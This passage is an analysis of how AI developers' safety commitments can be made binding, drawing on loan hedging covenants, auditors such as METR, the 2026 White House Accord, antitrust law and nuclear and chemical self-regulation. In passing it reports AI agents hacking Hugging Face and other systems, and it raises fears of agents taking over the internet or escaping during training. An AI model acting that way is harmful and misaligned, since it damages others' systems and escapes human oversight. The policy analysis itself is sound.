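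- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of these had made its models meaningfully more dangerous. Its new policy of October 2024 extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal forecasts. Anthropic's reasons were that the shorter deadline led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably.

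It made two similar changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May, the month it first applied the third-level safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. It argued that the relevant threats did not require this protection.

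None of the explanations for these smaller changes mentions rivals. The company may have made the changes because of something it learned or because a requirement proved inconvenient, and either could have happened without competition. The changes also make compliance hard to score, because a developer that meets every requirement in its current policy may have removed those it would have failed to meet.

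## Commitment devices that make a safety measure costly to drop

A commitment device is an arrangement a firm makes in advance so that dropping a promise later would hurt the firm or be impossible. It works only if someone can detect a breach, someone gains by punishing it, and the firm cannot easily rewrite the promise. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because its own board could replace the policy and nobody outside the company could claim a penalty.

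Suppose a developer would gain $300 million by skipping a month of promised tests. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing, and would then act 80% of the time, the developer faces a 40% chance of punishment. The penalty must exceed $750 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. But if the developer can first cancel the promise at a cost of $50 million in bad publicity, even a larger penalty won't deter it from dropping the tests, because cancelling leaves it $250 million ahead.

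### Lenders that require hedging

A borrower has a reason to promise to hedge and then stop. Hedging makes default less likely, so a lender that expects the firm to keep hedging may charge less interest. Once the firm has the money, its shareholders may prefer to take the risk, since the lender would bear part of any loss. Many loan agreements therefore contain terms, called covenants, that require the borrower to hedge.

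*Risk Hedging and Loan Covenants* (Babenko, Bessembinder and Tserlukevich, 2024) found hedging terms in more than 85% of the loan agreements of US oil and gas producers. More than half of the agreements set a minimum level of hedging. An earlier version of the research, *Debt Financing and Risk Management* (Babenko and Tserlukevich, 2020), found that the minimum averaged 54% of production where a loan specified it as a share. Many borrowers also had to report their hedges to the lender, some of them every quarter.

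These terms do well on all three tests. The lender sees the hedges, loses money if the borrower defaults, and can cut off credit. Under a 2010 agreement, if SandRidge Energy ended hedges that supported at least 7.5% of its credit limit, the limit would automatically fall by the amount they had supported. The borrower cannot change such a term without the lender's consent.

The terms also seem to change what firms do. Producers hedged more after taking on debt that required it, while other debt had no significant effect. Lenders might have imposed the terms on firms that were going to hedge anyway, so Babenko and Tserlukevich looked at how often each bank required hedging from its other borrowers in the same year. Wells Fargo set a minimum in 83% of cases and Bank of America in 33%. Borrowing had a stronger effect on hedging when the bank usually required it. This makes reverse causation less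 likely, though firms that dislike hedging may choose more lenient banks.

The pandemic tested these promises in early 2020, when the oil price fell from over $60 a barrel to under $20. In March, the shares of producers with minimum hedging requirements had returns about 9.6% higher than those of other producers. Voluntary hedges gave no clear protection once the researchers accounted for the requirements. The researchers suggest that firms sold their voluntary hedges as prices fell, much as some US banks sold their interest-rate swaps in 2022, but they did not observe the sales directly.

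Lenders also reward a commitment to hedge. In *Hedge Commitments and Agency Costs of Debt*, Beatty, Chen and Zhang (2011) compared 2,338 bank loans. Borrowers whose loans required them to hedge their interest-rate risk paid lower rates than similar borrowers that did not hedge. Borrowers that hedged voluntarily did not pay lower rates on average, but those with cautious accounting did. Beatty and colleagues argue that cautious accounting makes a firm less likely to sell a hedge just to report a profit.

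Campello, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *The Real and Financial Implications of Corporate Hedging*, are more optimistic about voluntary hedging. They studied 2,718 loans and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in hedging cut the interest margin by 0.54 percentage points, from an average of 1.89. They reason that lenders would not offer this discount if firms often dropped their hedges afterwards. But they did not measure whether lenders required the hedging, so some of the discount may have gone to firms that were obliged to hedge. A firm may also keep a promise to hedge because it needs to deal with its bank again. Collateral is rare in currency hedging, which Hommel and Piquard take as a sign that other forms of commitment work.

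The lender enforces these terms for its own benefit, which limits how far they protect anyone else. *Corporate Hedging Contract Rights and Basis Risk* reports that hedges ended early in 60% of defaults. When Saratoga Resources ran into trouble in 2010, its lenders' agent sold all the company's hedges to repay its debt, which left the company unprotected when it was weakest.

### When disclosure discourages protection

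Oil producers report the details of their hedges privately to a lender. If competitors can see the hedges too, a firm may have a reason to hedge less.

*The Effects of Disclosure Policy on Risk Management Incentives and Market Entry* (Hoang and Ruckes, 2014) models a firm that has a market to itself. A possible rival looks at the firm's profit to judge whether the market is worth entering. Part of that profit reflects the quality of the market. The rest comes from temporary luck, such as a change in commodity prices, and hedging removes that part.

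In one example, the quality of the market averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and luck has a standard deviation of 10. The rival gains by entering only if quality is above 58. Suppose the rival cannot see whether the firm hedges and assumes that it does. The rival then enters if the firm's profit is above 58. This happens 34.5% of the time if the firm has hedged and 36.0% if it hasn't, because unhedged luck makes very high profits more common. The firm does better to hedge because hedging makes entry less likely.

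If the firm has to disclose whether it hedges, the rival can take that into account when deciding whether to enter. A high profit at an unhedged firm is partly luck, so the rival enters only if the profit is above 60. An unhedged firm then faces entry 32.7% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a hedged one. The firm therefore drops its hedge to make its profits harder for the rival to interpret.

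The difference is small, and the model leaves out the usual benefits of hedging, which could easily outweigh it. The model also assumes the rival would stay out unless it saw good news. Leading AI developers already have strong rivals, so entry itself matters less to them.

Publishing safety work could still create a similar problem. The results of a thorough test for dangerous capabilities may show rivals what a model can do and which lines of research are worth copying. A developer that had to publish every result might choose cruder tests. This is a reason to give the details to a confidential auditor while still disclosing whether a safety measure exists. Rivals would learn very little about how to train a better model from an announcement that a filter checks every request.

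### Safety frameworks and company structures

The main arrangements for holding AI developers to their promises all do worse on the three tests than a hedging term in a loan.

| Arrangement | Who can see a breach? | Who gains by punishing it? | Can the developer rewrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging term in a loan | The lender, through regular reports | The lender | Only with the lender's consent |
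| Safety framework | Mostly the developer itself | Nobody has a direct financial claim | Yes, by a decision of its board |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, if they get the information | Trustees have no financial reward, but can replace directors | Yes, by amending the trust's powers |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board and state attorneys general | Neither has a financial reward, but both have a public duty | Not entirely on its own |
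| Investor liability | Investors, often only after a leak or accident | Shareholders who lost money | It cannot undo past statements, but can promise less |
| Customer contract | Customers, if the breach affects them | Customers who can claim damages | Usually when the contract ends |
| Insurance | The insurer, if it can inspect | The insurer | Yes, by giving up the cover |
| Outside audit | The auditor, within the access it has | The auditor may gain in reputation but lose access | Yes, if access is voluntary |

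Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's shares. Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a holding company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to the company's securities filing as reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). The founders lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

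The trust and the founders' share make it hard for public shareholders to force Anthropic to drop an expensive safety measure, but they don't make it hard for Anthropic's leaders to drop one themselves. The trust already existed when the company withdrew its promise to pause. Trustees without shares have less reason to put profit first, but they also lose no money if they allow a breach.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less. But Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce this duty, so people a model might harm cannot use it to hold the company to a safety promise.

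Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit foundation can appoint the directors of the for-profit company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the restructuring on conditions that included a safety committee able to halt a model's release. Their involvement makes those conditions harder to change than an ordinary company policy.

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The dispute was not about a specific safety measure, but it showed that a board with formal control of a company may be unable to use it if doing so could drive away most of the staff.

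### Investors, customers and insurers

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. They and their lawyers have a strong reason to look for false statements, and the company cannot rewrite what it has already told them.

This liability applies to deception, not to dropping a safety measure, so a developer that openly withdraws a promise has misled nobody about its new policy. A developer that fears lawsuits may also replace a precise promise with a vague one. Damages depend on what shareholders lost, so a secret breach that harms only outsiders may lead to little or no compensation. Chen and colleagues found no significant share price reaction to environmental violations, which suggests that this gap in liability could be large.

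Customers can write safety requirements into their contracts and claim damages if a developer breaks them. A hospital has good reason to insist on security for patients' data or on tests for dangerous medical errors, but less reason to pay for a filter that stops strangers from using the model to plan an attack. A large customer may also want weaker limits, as the US Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic.

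An insurer could make cover depend on safety measures, inspect the developer and charge more if it drops one. Suppose a policy pays for the first $1 billion of harm from an accident, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 6% to 2%. If the insurer charges only enough to cover expected claims, the premium is $20 million a year with the measure and $60 million without it. A developer that wants the cover will keep the measure if it costs less than $40 million a year.

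If an accident would do $100 billion of harm, though, the measure is worth $4 billion a year to society. The insurer counts only the part of the harm it would have to pay for, so it would let the developer drop a measure costing $50 million in exchange for the higher premium. Insurance is therefore less useful for catastrophes than for accidents that an insurer can afford to cover in full.

### What an auditor could check at Anthropic

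In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI developers to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", in a passage quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was the first group to get this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

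METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data over eleven weeks and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

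Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible and resembles the problem in Hoang and Ruckes' model, where useful information also helps a competitor. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

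Redactions mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Midway through the November assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. This gap matters more for a promise about safety spending, because outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July.

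METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

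The auditor's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that outsiders could not have seen. The public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

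After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's criticism may have contributed to that statement, but so may the legal risk of misleading investors or Anthropic's own new forecasts.

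Gyges had argued in September that METR was too small and too close socially to AI companies, and that it had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR's later criticism counts against the fear that it would stay silent, but it still has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

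An audit would do more to stop a developer from dropping a safety measure if a bad result triggered a penalty from someone else. Campello and colleagues describe loans that let a bank raise the interest rate after lending the money. A developer could agree to pay a higher rate if an auditor found that it had dropped a safety measure. On a $50 billion loan, an extra half percentage point would cost $250 million a year. The penalty would have to be larger to deter the developer that stood to gain $300 million from skipping a month of tests, even if the auditor was certain to notice.

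### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also promise to keep a safety measure only if its rivals keep theirs. Anthropic, for example, has said it would join a coordinated slowdown if rivals verifiably did the same.

A developer can promise to keep a safety measure only as long as its rival does. This promise suits an assurance game, in which a developer that trusts its rival to keep the measure has no reason to break the promise.

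A developer does not need to be certain that its rival will keep the safety measure. In the earlier two-developer example, when losing to a safe rival is worth 60, a developer does better to keep the measure if it thinks its rival is more than about 40% likely to do the same. An audit could help even without a penalty, by showing each developer that the other is still keeping its promise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because each developer would like the other to believe its promise and would then break it.

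A conditional promise can still be enforced with a smaller penalty. When losing is worth 40, a developer gains 0.9 by cutting the measure if its rival keeps it and 5.1 if its rival cuts it too. A penalty above 0.9 is therefore enough to enforce a conditional promise, while a promise to keep the measure whatever the rival does would need one above 5.1. The smaller penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but both developers could still cut the measure, since neither would then owe a penalty.

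### Could a binding promise help a careless rival?

The main objection to a binding promise is that it may let a developer that takes fewer precautions take the lead. Anthropic made this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

In the two-developer example, a promise by one developer to keep the measure still reduces the danger, though it leaves that developer worse off. If both cut the measure, the chance of disaster is 20%. If one keeps it, the chance falls to 15.5%, but that developer wins only 30% of the time.

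The objection is stronger if the careful developer would be much safer than its rival even without the measure. Suppose its model would then have an 8% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 20% for the rival's. If the careful developer dropped the measure and won half the time, the overall risk would be 14%, lower than the 15.5% with the promise. In this example, the promise raises the overall risk whenever the careful developer's risk without the measure would be below 11%. A developer that makes this argument should therefore explain why it would remain so much safer after dropping the measure.

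A developer can also bind itself to measures that reduce its lead only slightly. For instance, a promise to let auditors inspect its safety spending should slow it down much less than a promise to stop training. The risk of helping a careless rival is therefore a stronger argument against an unconditional pause than against binding promises in general.

Another way to keep some flexibility is to let lenders approve exceptions to a loan agreement. Saratoga Resources' 2008 agreement required it to hedge between 60% and 80% of production from its existing wells unless the lenders approved an exception in writing. A developer could likewise let an independent body release it from a promise if a careless rival was about to overtake it. That body would then decide whether the excuse was valid, whereas OpenAI makes that judgment itself under its clause on careless rivals. But the body would also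 need reliable information about the rival, which an auditor with access to only one company cannot provide.

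## Industry-wide agreements among AI developers

If every leading developer made the same promise and let auditors in, each could find out what the others were doing. In the second half of 2026 the leading American developers moved towards such an agreement. By early December they had committed to outside audits, but not to any limit on how fast or how far they would advance.

### What an agreement has to do

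Members of an industry-wide agreement need a limit they can measure, such as a cap on the computing power each company uses for research, which an auditor can check. A promise to develop AI carefully is too vague to enforce. Members also have to catch anyone who exceeds the limit and impose a serious penalty. The agreement also has to last despite competition from developers that never joined.

Members can punish a breach by abandoning the agreement, without going to court. Suppose going slowly together is worth $100 million a month more to each developer than racing, and the agreement is due to last 12 months. A member that secretly speeds up gains an extra $300 million a month until the others notice, and then everyone races. Cheating loses money overall if the others notice after one month, because the cheat gains $300 million but loses $1.1 billion over the remaining 11 months. It is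 profitable if they notice after four months, when the cheat has gained $1.2 billion and loses only $800 million.

A developer therefore gains by cheating if the cheating stays hidden for more than three months. When the agreement has only four months left, that threshold falls to one month. Audits would have to become faster as the agreement neared its end, or as one developer neared a permanent win. The same reasoning underlies Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

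In an assurance game, an audit may be enough by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, it matters only if it leads to a penalty.

### The leaders call for a slowdown

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did | What they only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | | A standards body |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic | Limits on the pace of AI, first among democracies and then worldwide |
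| 29 September | Six AI and chip companies | Signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits | Turning these steps into law at some later date |
| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | | Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |
| 4 December | Jared Kaplan, Anthropic | Published Anthropic's results on OpenAI's suggested yardstick | Further collaboration |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | Restricted access to their findings on weaknesses in cryptography | |

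Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research.

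Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outsiders confirm it, but he did not propose to halt training. Anthropic committed only to the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators lasting access. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

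*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. All three supported slowing down, but none said by how much, and Hassabis said the details still needed work.

The timing of the industry's call for restraint gives some reason to doubt its sincerity. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. As Berkowitz points out, calling for restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape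 regulation in their own favour.

Sacks's challenge works less well in an assurance game, where a developer can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. Its refusal would not show that it was insincere. The developer could still show good faith by opening itself to inspection, as Anthropic did.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a way to put pressure on AI companies without an agreement. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work for measures that researchers care about and can see from outside. It would be less effective for a costly slowdown, since some researchers would rather join the company with the most advanced model. By November, Amodei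 wanted legislation that included a speed limit.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys advanced models should have four layers of control:

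- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the response

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The need for the outer two layers was plain on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

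No law or contract enforces the accord, which sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. The signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored the accord would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. A listed company that falsely claimed to comply could also face investor lawsuits.

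The audits could also vary a great deal. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry them out or what makes an auditor independent. Two developers could both keep the commitment even if one gave experts full access and the other hired a firm that had helped design the controls under review and limited it to a few easy questions. Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real.

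Gan estimated what the accord might achieve in the model of three racing labs, which starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But safer AI systems make speed less dangerous, so the labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%.

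A promise by one lab to slow down does little better. If that lab adopts the very slow pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut their share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction Gan finds when a common rule binds every lab. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

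This last result depends on an assumption that may be too pessimistic. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps it, so none can punish a rival for speeding up. With good monitoring, the threat of a renewed race could keep labs to a voluntary pledge for a time, as in the example of the 12-month agreement. The accord does not yet create that threat, because it sets no limit on speed.

### How two older industries policed themselves

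The American nuclear and chemical industries each set up a safety programme after a disaster. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) explains that they joined because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

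INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from other companies' plants. It shares the plants' ratings privately with the industry's chief executives, so a weak performer faces embarrassment in front of its peers. The ratings also affect what a plant pays for insurance. By the industry's figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000.

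INPO probably deserves only part of the credit, because the federal regulator tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same period. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

Peer pressure also had limits. INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's warnings carried much more weight once the government had shown it would shut a reactor.

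The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association made it a condition of membership from 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, but at first nobody outside the companies had to verify that they did, and there were no explicit penalties.

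*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' environmental improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members.

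A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, which may have weakened its incentive to do so. The association later required independent certification.

The accord falls between these two programmes. It provides for outside auditors, which Responsible Care originally lacked, but it has no equivalent of INPO's insurance charges or the regulator that backs them. AI developers do share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident could bring restrictions on the whole industry.

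Peer inspection would also be harder among AI developers because they compete directly, which the nuclear plant operators of the 1980s mostly did not. Those operators were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not helping a competitor. OpenAI would be much less willing to let Anthropic's engineers study how it trains its models. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors who work for none of the developers, and they would have to learn about the newest methods without the daily experience of working at one.

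### Choosing what to limit

On 30 November, two months after the accord, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The accord has no such limits. The proposed limits would move over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

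They took up an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better predictions. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8. Every developer could run the same calculation on the same text. That is simpler than testing for dangerous capabilities, where the result depends on how hard the testers try to get the best out of the model.

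Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that the yardstick misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or at working alone for days without making it better at predicting text. Two developers that have both reached the limit on perplexity can therefore keep racing through reinforcement learning, the one kind of training that the limit doesn't cover. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August. An agreement based on a poor measure could thus have worse results than intended, by shifting effort to training that nobody is measuring.

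A cap on computing power for research would cover both kinds of training, but it would not limit progress from methods that achieve more with the same chips. Several measures together would be harder to game than one, but they would also give the members more to disagree about. Encouragingly, Anthropic published its figures before anyone had settled the rules.

Developers have found it easier to act together on a narrow danger. After their models discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to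 stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

This is a real joint step by two close rivals, but an easy one. Keeping the findings private costs them few sales, and both would suffer if criminals used the findings against banks or the companies themselves. They did not announce a halt to the research, which would have cost them more.

### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

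Competition law gives developers a reason to be careful about any such agreement. In the earlier three-firm example, each firm with a cost of 40, hedged or not, makes 15 units, the price is 55, and each earns 225. If the three agreed to make only 10 units each, the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 300, at their customers' expense. An agreement among AI developers to release fewer or weaker models would also limit what competitors supply, even if its purpose is safety.

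The main American law on agreements among competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits those "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, applies this law to the steps developers might take together.

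| Joint step | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about cyber threats | A 2015 law exempts it from antitrust law when it serves cybersecurity |
| Sharing safety methods and reports of incidents | Probably subject to the rule of reason; some of it may fall under the 2015 exemption |
| Testing one another's models | Probably subject to the rule of reason, with more uncertainty for unreleased models |
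| Setting common safety standards | Probably subject to the rule of reason |
| Pausing development together after a dangerous result | Could count as a restriction of output, a classic antitrust violation |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators. A company's lawyers can consider a collaboration too risky even if it would survive in court, because a firm that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the damage it caused.

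A company that slows down alone does not break antitrust rules, because a violation requires an agreement. But a company's own decision can be hard to distinguish from an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead argues that the two could then have an agreement to restrict output.

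An existing law protects some joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual harm. The law expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, which are the ones that would matter most in a race. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to pauses that developers can tie to a specific danger, provided the pauses are temporary, public and open to review. The antitrust agencies could also issue new guidance to replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

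A slowdown plausibly differs from an ordinary cartel. In Gan's model, labs shift computing power from research to serving customers, so people could use existing models more while they wait longer for better ones. Gan does not show that customers would be better off overall, because the model has no prices. But the difference suggests that developers could reasonably agree on the pace of research while still competing on price and on how much they sell.

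AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company.

### Would the leaders gain from a slowdown?

Critics with very different politics have made the same charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

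Whether the leading developer gains from an agreement depends on the kind of limit it sets. Suppose the leader earns an extra $300 million a month from its best model until a rival matches it, and the nearest rival is four months behind. If the agreement halves everyone's speed, the rival needs eight months to catch up, and the leader earns $2.4 billion from its lead instead of $1.2 billion. If the agreement caps models at the leader's present level, the rival still catches up in four months, and the leader cannot pull further ahead.

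A leader that cared only about profit would therefore prefer a speed limit, and a follower would prefer a ceiling. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, while Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to a ceiling. These positions are consistent with self-interest if Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf believed. But the evidence is weak, because Amodei also wanted common safety standards, OpenAI's ceilings would rise over time, and the two companies' leading models have been close.

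A developer's costly actions are better evidence of its commitment than its proposals are. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the delay did not leave OpenAI short of money. By the end of the month, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

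A slowdown motivated by profit could still be useful. The life insurers that hedged also did so for their own benefit, and this made their policyholders safer. The danger is that leading developers design the rules to keep others out, for example by requiring very expensive audits. Desai warns that such audits would exclude smaller developers, and suggests matching the requirements to the risk. An agreement that applied only to the most capable models would exempt most small companies.

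### Developers outside the agreement

No Chinese company signed the accord. Amodei conceded in September that American companies' lead over Chinese ones limits how much democracies can slow down. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and the members of an agreement halve their own speed. The members then lose half a month of their lead every month, so it is gone after a year. By then they have gained six months for safety research, equal to the lead they gave up.

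The members' lead may last longer than this, because followers partly depend on leaders. Some Chinese developers use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters reported that one American official saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If a slowdown in the United States cut the followers' speed by a quarter, the six-month lead would last two years instead of one.

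Developers outside an agreement can also take customers from its members. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). They choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. If an agreement made American models weaker or more expensive, more customers would probably switch to Chinese ones, and members would have a stronger reason to leave the agreement.

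An agreement on safeguards can bind the developer that publishes an open-weight model, but not the thousands of people who then run or modify it. Restrictions on dangerous knowledge face a similar limit. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that research should not be slowed, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. To restrict what the public can do with AI, an agreement would have to cover every developer able to publish a sufficiently dangerous model.

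The objection that some developers will remain outside an agreement is weaker for measures that protect against a developer's own accidents. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their agents from escaping during training, fewer agents will escape, regardless of what Chinese developers do. Audits of that work would also do little to reduce the American lead.

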